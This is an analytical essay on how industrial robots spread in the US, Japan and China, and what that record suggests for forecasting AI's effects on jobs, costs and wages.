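Only about 2 percent of American firms used robots in the years up to 2018, according to *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which used a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms in all industries. Most of the rest were shops, restaurants, offices and other businesses with little use for an industrial robot, so the share is much higher in manufacturing. The states with the highest shares of factories with robots in 2019 were Iowa, at 18.6 percent, and Michigan, at 18.5 percent, according to ITIF's *The Midwest and Great Plains Are Regional Leaders in Industrial Robot Usage* (2022).

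But 39.5 percent of Michigan's manufacturing employees worked in factories with robots, so those factories employed, on average, nearly three times as many people as factories without them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) shows the same pattern nationally. In industries such as transportation equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber, more than 30 percent of employees worked in plants with robots.

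According to *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*, large factories are far more likely than small ones to have robots, and a factory's age seems to be a much weaker predictor than its size.

Several costs gave large factories an advantage. Joseph Engelberger thought that maintenance made it uneconomical to have fewer than three robots at one site. In the early 1980s, three separate robots cost $300,000 to $400,000 to install. A factory with 1,000 workers could spread that cost over a much larger output than a workshop with 20.

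A factory is also more likely to have robots if others in the same industry and metropolitan area have them, according to *Robot Hubs and the Use of Robotics in US Manufacturing Establishments* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2025). The paper suggests that firms may learn from their neighbors, which would fit Mansfield's model. *Robot Hubs* (Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the research, reported that areas with unusually many robots also tend to have robot integrators. Integrators may make robots easier to install, or they may open offices where the customers already are.

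American businesses also spent only 1.1 percent of their equipment budgets on robotic equipment in 2022, a total of $12.96 billion for robotic equipment, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Capital Expenditures for Robotic Equipment*.

### Japan and the United States

The Los Angeles Times reported that Japan had 176,000 industrial robots in 1991 and the United States had 37,000. The industrial robot was an American invention, and in 1974 the two countries had about the same number. Some early comparisons exaggerated Japan's lead because the Japanese industry association counted simple machines that other countries did not regard as robots. Tani excluded those machines from the count and found that Japan still had about seven times as many robots per manufacturing worker as the United States in 1985.

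A Commerce Department analyst told the *Los Angeles Times* that robots had spread faster in countries such as Japan and Germany because workers there were harder to find and more expensive. Tani's figures for 1984 allow a test of the second part:

| Country | Hourly manufacturing wage | Robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $9.19 | 0.75 |
| Japan | $6.82 | 5.55 |
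| Sweden | $6.51 | 3.57 |
| West Germany | $5.44 | 0.88 |
| Britain | $4.89 | 0.48 |
| Belgium | $4.88 | 1.13 |
| Italy | $4.86 | 0.62 |
| France | $4.08 | 0.58 |

The United States had the highest wages and fewer robots per worker than four of the other countries. Wages account statistically for 81 percent of the variation in robots per worker among the other seven countries, but only 19 percent when the United States is included. Tani pointed out that the dollar was unusually strong in 1984, and that the United States would fit the pattern at 124 yen to the dollar, close to the rate in 1987. But firms had already bought these robots by 1984, and the dollar was worth more than 200 yen in every year they were buying them. Wages also can't explain why Belgium had more than twice as many robots per worker as Britain.

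A shortage of workers better explains Japan's case. Unemployment there was under 3 percent in the early 1980s, while in the United States it reached nearly 10 percent. A Japanese factory that wanted to expand might not have found enough people at any normal wage. Sweden, which had low unemployment and many robots, also fits this explanation, but Belgium doesn't, because more than a tenth of its workforce was unemployed. Tani warned, however, that in such a small country one large company could account for much of the robot total.

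Japan's government also encouraged robots. Hogge and Cutchin list a leasing company that gave robot makers a ready market, interest-free loans to members of the robot association for market research and testing, and faster tax write-offs for buyers. These measures probably helped smaller firms, which could rent a robot instead of buying one. But the leasing company started only in 1980, and by Tani's count the number of robots in Japan had already grown from 1,000 in 1974 to 9,100 in 1979, or 55 percent a year, compared with 46 percent a year from 1980 to 1985. The subsidies didn't start the boom, but they may still have had some effect, since growth rates usually fall as numbers rise.

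The two countries also used robots differently. Japan had many assembly robots in its electrical and electronics industry, while most other countries relied more on welding robots in car plants. Japan's large electronics industry could therefore explain some of its lead, but not most of it, because Mansfield compared firms within the same industries and found that the Japanese ones used four to eight times as many robots per employee in 1985.

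The lower return that Japanese firms demanded accounts for a larger part of the gap. If they would have used half as many robots when held to the return American firms required, the gap would shrink from a factor of four to eight to a factor of two to four. Scarce labor may explain some of the rest, but Mansfield's survey can't separate its effect from differences in management or in what the factories made.

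Tani described the gap between countries in robot use as a delay. From 1974 to 1985, robots per worker grew by about 47 percent a year in six large economies, and the United States was 4.3 years behind Japan, West Germany 4.9 and Britain 7.5. Tani thought these delays could help predict how other countries would develop. On that basis, the United States would have matched Japan's 1985 level of robots per worker by about 1990, which would have required roughly 145,000 robots, but in 1991 it had about a quarter of that number.

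The prediction failed because a delay measured in years stays constant only if the growth rate does. When the number of robots per worker grows by 47 percent a year, a country with a seventh of the leader's level is about five years behind. At 10 percent a year, the same country is about 20 years behind, even though it still has a seventh of the leader's level.

### The rise of China

China has been the largest market for industrial robots since 2013. It had more than a million in use by 2021 and 2,027,190 in 2024, or 43 percent of the world's total, according to Müller. Japan had 10 percent.

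Rising wages may be the explanation. Chinese manufacturing pay has grown quickly for decades while robots have become cheaper, so the ratio of robot prices to wages that Tani studied has fallen. Chinese robot makers, which supplied 55 percent of the home market in 2025, have probably contributed to the fall by competing on price. High wages can't be the explanation, because Chinese factory workers still earn much less than Japanese or American ones.

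National and local governments in China have subsidized both the makers and the buyers of robots, so it is hard to tell how many robots firms would have bought without the subsidies. Müller doubts that subsidies are enough on their own, since they reach only firms that already see robots as a solution to their problems.

China's mix of industries also favors robots, because the country makes much of the world's electronics and more cars than any other. But the simplest explanation for its enormous lead in the number of robots is the size of its manufacturing workforce. On a rough estimate of 100 million manufacturing workers, China had about 200 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, close to the world average of 177.

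### World totals and the industry's forecasts

About 5 million industrial robots were in use worldwide at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation, a trade body, calculates this operational stock from past sales, assuming that a robot lasts 12 years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots that year, but the stock grew by only about 400,000, so roughly three in ten of the new robots offset old ones that dropped out of the count.

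| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China installed 59 percent of the total, about nine times as many as the United States, which passed Japan to become the second-largest market.

The federation publishes a forecast each September for the year already in progress, and its last three had mixed results:

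| Year | Federation's forecast | Result | Error | Error from assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | over 590,000 | 541,302 | 9% too high | 2% too high |
| 2024 | 541,000 | 542,076 | under 1% | under 1% |
| 2025 | 575,000 | just over 600,000 | 4% too low | 10% too low |

These errors are tiny compared with those of the early 1980s, but the federation was forecasting only a few months ahead. Repeating the previous year's figure would have worked about as well on average. In 2025 the whole error came from China, where Müller had expected growth of around 10 percent. The about 29,000 extra robots installed there exceeded the worldwide shortfall in the forecast.

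The International Federation of Robotics now expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or growth of about 7 percent a year. Installations grew by about 10 percent a year from 2014 to 2025, but by less than 4 percent a year after 2021.

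## What the record says about forecasts of AI and work

Factory robots took decades to spread, and people still install the wiring in cars. Robots are a good reference class for AI only where the same obstacles exist, because AI software differs from a robot in ways that affect its cost and how quickly firms can start using it. Where those obstacles exist, a forecaster can expect AI to take over work slowly and unevenly.

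### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. By "normal" they mean that people should think about AI as they would about any other powerful technology. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay, divides the process into four stages and names what slows each one:

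| Stage | Example from software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | Coding tools | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals building simple apps | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Most of these obstacles also held back factory robots. Reliability is the clearest example, since a robot that fits a part 99 times in 100 would keep stopping a fast assembly line. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes a similar problem with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An agent that scores 70 percent on a test might succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks every time, in which case a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or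 it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 percent of the time, which would make it much less useful. None of the agent tests his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team then tested models released by three leading companies over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

The need to reorganize work is another obstacle. Before electricity, a factory had one large steam engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with electric power and kept everything else, which didn't work well. It took about 40 years to develop factories that made good use of electricity, with power wherever a machine needed it and the machines arranged to suit the flow of work. Narayanan thinks offices will need a similar reorganization to make good use of AI,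 and that it has barely started.

Firms may also lack people to install AI, just as they lack robot integrators. AI as Normal Technology mentions that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models into their work. If most firms need this help, the number of available engineers will limit how fast AI spreads.

Finally, a task is usually only part of a job. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody can maintain and answer for. He estimates that writing and debugging took about a third of the work even before AI. If AI did that third instantly and changed nothing else, the same people would produce 1.5 times as much software. Numerical control had a similar limit, because it guided the cutter but left the machinist to clamp and measure the part.

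### The case for fast change

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast that by about 2027 AI would be something like a "drop-in remote worker" that a firm could give a computer account and assign work, as it would a new employee. He expected earlier models to spread slowly because each took so much effort to integrate. A drop-in worker would need far less, so its economic effects could arrive quite suddenly.

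He had good reasons to think AI could spread faster than robots. A manufacturer has to build and ship every robot, and an engineer has to install it. After one factory gets a robot to weld a bracket, other factories still have to buy their own robots and fixtures. But once an AI company has trained a model to do a task, all its customers can use the model the same day if there are enough chips to run it.

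AI can also work without much of the special preparation that robots needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that uses ordinary programs through the screen, for example to fill in forms and update customer records. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. Tidy records, written procedures and permission to open the right files are a rough equivalent of fixtures, but offices already have many of these in place for their human employees, whereas a factory had to build fixtures especially for the robot.

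The biggest difference may be that AI can reduce its own integration cost by doing some of the work, which robots never did. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can install and test software and troubleshoot problems it finds on the screen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the argument that more advanced systems could adapt to each organization and learn on the job, so the slow spread of earlier technologies would no longer be a guide.

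### How each side answers the other

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that making AI available is not the same as getting people to use it well. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after it reached 100 million users in two months, a figure often cited by people who expect fast change. It had about 200 million users a year later. That argument looks weak now, since OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Their point about how people use AI is stronger, because user totals count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who delegates half a job.

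They also doubt that better AI can remove obstacles outside the computer. A new medical treatment may need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly AI designs it. They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, but admit they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay by the blogger oliviahelens, objects to using past technologies as the reference class. Even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, AI may not keep behaving like electricity. The objection is fair, but it gives forecasters no dates to use instead. oliviahelens also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on the narrower question of whether the labor market will be unrecognizable by 2035.

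Narayanan believes that AI must learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, where learning takes time and mistakes can have serious consequences. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, challenged this view in their debate, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by asking whether AI could instead learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulated workplaces. Narayanan agreed that if it could, that would be strong evidence against his view.

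Cotra then asked about an agent that was reliable enough to do someone's shopping but too slow and expensive to sell. He said that would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect high costs to last. So they agree about price and disagree mainly about reliability. Robots were different, since a factory could have a reliable welding robot and still wait many years for it to pay for itself.

Cotra also pointed out that the last firm to adopt AI matters little if the first ones can already change the world. Slow adopters still matter a lot for employment forecasts, because they employ people too.

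### Capability, cost and output

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models scored about 21 percent.

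No robot in this history improved as much in 13 months. However, the projects come with a brief and the necessary files, so someone has already decided what to make, which is the first part of the job.

An AI that succeeds 41 percent of the time would be useless on an assembly line, but it can save money on freelance work if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking it costs $60. The client tries AI first and hires the professional only if the AI fails.

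| AI success rate | Average cost per project |
|---|---|
| No AI | $600 |
| 2.5% | $665 |
| 21% | $554 |
| 41.3% | $432 |

In this example, AI starts to save money once it succeeds about 13 percent of the time. Using it would have wasted money in October 2025 and saved more than a quarter of the cost a year later. The saving shrinks if mistakes are hard to find or do damage before anyone notices, so the reliability a firm needs varies greatly from task to task.

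AI has also become cheaper much faster than robots did. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of math, science and games of skill has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and cites other research that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of math problems and 3.2-fold on another. Even the lowest of these estimates is far faster than the fall in robot prices, which was 40 percent from 1990 to 1999, or about 5.5 percent a year. But the AI figures are for a fixed score, so a firm that keeps switching to the newest model for harder work may not see its bill fall.

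Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Narayanan's estimate that coding is a third of software work implies a similar gap. If programmers code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the time per release falls from 1 to 2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 2.8) = 0.79, which allows 27 percent more releases. The close match is partly luck, because his estimate is rough and 180 percent is the top of a range. Downloads did not keep pace with releases, so some of the extra software may have found few users.

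### Who uses AI at work

In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, published in August 2026, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. This is closer to displacement than using a chatbot is, but the answers don't show how much work shifted to AI or whether anyone lost a job.

Firms have reported less AI use. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the share of firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from under 4 percent in autumn 2023 to about 10 percent in autumn 2025. However, the survey gives a five-person workshop the same weight as a bank.

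The share of working time spent using AI is a better measure of how much work has changed than the share of people who use it. Narayanan's slides give an early estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. The slides put the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours. The figures are too old to describe 2026, but they show that many people can use a technology while output changes little. There was a similar gap in the early decades of numerical control.

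*AI and the Two Margins of Work* offers a longer comparison. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) measures how many years each technology took to get from a breakthrough to a usable product, and from there to a mass standard:

| Technology | Breakthrough to first usable product | Product to mass standard |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 14 years (1882 to 1896) | not given |
| Computing | 6 years (1971 to 1977) | 4 years (the IBM PC, 1981) |
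| AI | 6 years (2012 to 2019) | 4 years (ChatGPT, 2022) |

By these dates, AI has spread about as fast as the personal computer, but the result depends heavily on which events count. The starting point for AI is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that hardly anyone used at work. A later starting point would make AI look faster.

Effects on employment are still hard to see in national figures. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that the immediate effects of generative AI on jobs and productivity were modest and much smaller than experiments had suggested. Young people may be an exception. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* cites a finding that employment fell 16 percent, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Hunt and Hunt had a similar worry in 1983 about robots and first-time job seekers.

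### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters in the early 1980s expected American factories to have far more robots by 1990 than they ended up having. But many forecasts of AI's abilities have predicted slower progress than actually occurred, so pushing every date back because of the robot forecasts would have led to serious mistakes about AI.

In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, would reach 12.7 percent by June 2022. It reached 50.3 percent (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*). In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and forecasters with excellent past records expected it in 2035. AI models reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

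Stuart Elliott's 2014 forecast was wrong mainly about the order of events. In Issues in Science and Technology, he imagined that machines might take over much of the work in sales, administration, construction, maintenance and food service, while people moved into health care, education, science, engineering and law. He thought it might take several more decades of research for machines to acquire the more advanced language and reasoning those fields need. In fact, AI has advanced much faster at writing programs and analyzing data than robots have at cooking or construction, so a displaced cook who retrained as a programmer because of this forecast would have moved into work where automation was advancing faster.

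Forecasts have often predicted that AI would change jobs sooner than it did. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that "people should stop training radiologists now". His prediction was about what AI could do, but his advice also depended on cost, adoption and demand. Employment of radiologists has since grown, even though they use AI enthusiastically.

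A forecaster can predict AI technology very well and still be wrong about its effects. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to predict both in a 2021 essay about what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who usually disagree with him, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". He has acknowledged that his predictions about its effects on society were mostly wrong, even in direction.

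### When automating a visual task pays

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the cost of building and running computer-vision systems with the wages they would save. Earlier measures of exposure to AI had mostly ignored cost. The paper found that only 23 percent of the wages paid for visual tasks that AI could do were for tasks that would be cost-effective to automate.

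"Beyond AI Exposure" gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad takes about 6 percent of a baker's time, so automating it would save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year, far less than the cost of a custom vision system. The paper calculates that even if costs fell 20 percent a year, automating most vision tasks of this kind would take decades to become worth the money.

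Svanberg and colleagues based their cost estimates on the technology of the time, when a firm usually had to collect and label pictures of its own products, then pay engineers to adapt a model to them. Many general AI models can now examine a photograph by following written instructions, and the company that trains the model spreads the cost over all its customers. The researchers had expected that selling vision as a shared service would make many more tasks worth automating, so this change fits their reasoning but makes their 23 percent figure out of date.

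Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall can't simply be applied to the bakery, because that figure comes from tests of math, science and games, and the bakery still has to buy a camera and put every ingredient in front of it. The bakery also may not save any money. Six percent of five bakers' work is less than a third of one job, so the bakery can't lay anyone off and saves money only if the bakers have something else useful to do.

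### A forecast in three dates

A forecaster can avoid some of these confusions by giving separate dates for when a machine will be able to do a task, when it will be affordable, and when most firms that could benefit will be using it.

Suppose that in January 2027 an AI service first becomes reliable enough for some office task, at ten times the cost of a person. Its cost then falls 13-fold a year. In the same month, a robot cell first becomes reliable enough for some factory task, at twice its cost threshold, and its cost falls 5 percent a year. The waiting times until they become affordable are:

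AI service: ln(10) ÷ ln(13) = 0.90 years, or about 11 months

Robot cell: ln(2) ÷ −ln(0.95) = 13.5 years

The forecaster needs an adoption lag to estimate the third date. Edwin Mansfield's figures for American industry give two possible values, about 5 years for numerical control and 12 for robots.

| | AI service | Robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Affordable | Late 2027 | Mid-2040 |
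| Adopted, with a lag of 5 years | Late 2032 | Mid-2045 |
| Adopted, with a lag of 12 years | Late 2039 | Mid-2052 |

Relative to the cost at which each becomes affordable, the AI service starts out five times as expensive as the robot, yet it becomes affordable more than 12 years earlier. A mistake about the AI service's starting cost hardly matters, because even at 100 times the cost of a person instead of 10, it becomes affordable in less than two years. If its cost falls 5-fold a year instead of 13-fold, the wait is 17 months instead of 11. The choice of adoption lag moves the final date by seven years, so a forecaster of AI should spend the most effort on that. Cost matters more for the robot. If it starts at three times the threshold instead of twice, the wait grows from 13.5 years to more than 21.

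Human checking can delay AI's cost advantage or prevent it. Suppose a person does the office task for $100, the AI service starts at $1,000, and checking each result takes $60 of someone's time. The AI's own cost must fall to $40 to match the person, which takes 15 months. If checking costs $100, the service never becomes cheaper than the person, even if the AI is free.

Each date also needs its own test. Evidence about the first comes from the share of real projects that AI completes acceptably, and evidence about the second from the full cost of each accepted result, including checking and corrections. For the third, the share of working time that involves AI is a better measure than the share of firms that use it. Aschenbrenner's forecast of a drop-in worker mostly concerns the first date, while Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades mostly concerns the third, so both could turn out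 to be right.

### When physical work is the bottleneck

These calculations suggest that AI could take over a lot of office work well before robots take over most manual work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* raises this possibility and defines remote work as anything a person can do entirely from home with a computer. Economists have tried to work out how this would affect wages.

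Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* models an economy in which either people or computers can do each task. Some tasks are bottlenecks, so output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of them or each unit becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do every bottleneck task with a finite amount of computing power. As computing power grows, a worker's wage approaches the cost of having a computer do the same work, and labor's share of total income approaches zero.

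Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption. Machines can do all the cognitive work, but at least one essential physical task remains impossible for them at any cost. Output then depends on both kinds of work:

output = (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much physical work matters. If β is 0.5 and computers do 100 times as much cognitive work while people do the same amount of physical work, output rises tenfold, because the square root of 100 is 10. In a perfectly competitive economy, workers receive a share β of total income, in this case half, so their pay also rises tenfold. Each hour of physical work is worth more because it is combined with much more cognitive work.

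This result depends on several assumptions besides the impossible task. It assumes that everyone who loses an office job can move into physical work. Workers' share also stays constant only because of the formula used. If cognitive work were a poorer substitute for physical work than the formula assumes, workers' share would rise as computing grew. If it were a better substitute, their share would shrink toward zero even though they still did all the physical work.

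The most doubtful assumption is that some tasks are impossible for machines. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time might rule some tasks out for robots. But people do these tasks with a brain that uses about 20 watts, so no law of physics seems to prevent a machine from doing them.

Bara also gives an example in which physical work takes a finite amount of computing, 10 million times as much per hour as cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22 percent a year. Cognitive work becomes fully automated after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92, and labor's share of income falls first to a half and then to zero.

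These dates are unreliable. The example puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations a year, but the paper's introduction gives the same number as a rate per second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the yearly figure should be about 3 × 10^29. With that correction, computers could already do all the cognitive work, and physical work would follow in about 6 years instead of 92. The example also has only 500,000 workers. Using 150 million, which is closer to the size of the American workforce, would raise the 6 years to about 34. AI computing has also been growing much faster than 22 percent a year, which would make all these dates earlier.

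In the example, computing power is also the only limit on robots. The history of robotics suggests that hands, touch, reliability and integration matter at least as much, and adding chips won't necessarily improve these as fast as it increases computing power.

If robots become cheap, physical work will no longer keep wages up. If a robot can do an essential job for $8 an hour, employers will have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work, however much the economy has grown. Labor's share of income then falls toward zero, as in Restrepo's original model.

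Robots would have to be plentiful as well as cheap to make. While they were scarce, firms would bid up the price of using them, and people would keep doing much of the work at higher wages. Suppose a country has 30 million people in physical jobs and each robot can replace two of them. Replacing them all would take 15 million robots, or 15 years of production at a million a year, the capacity Tesla plans for its humanoid production line.
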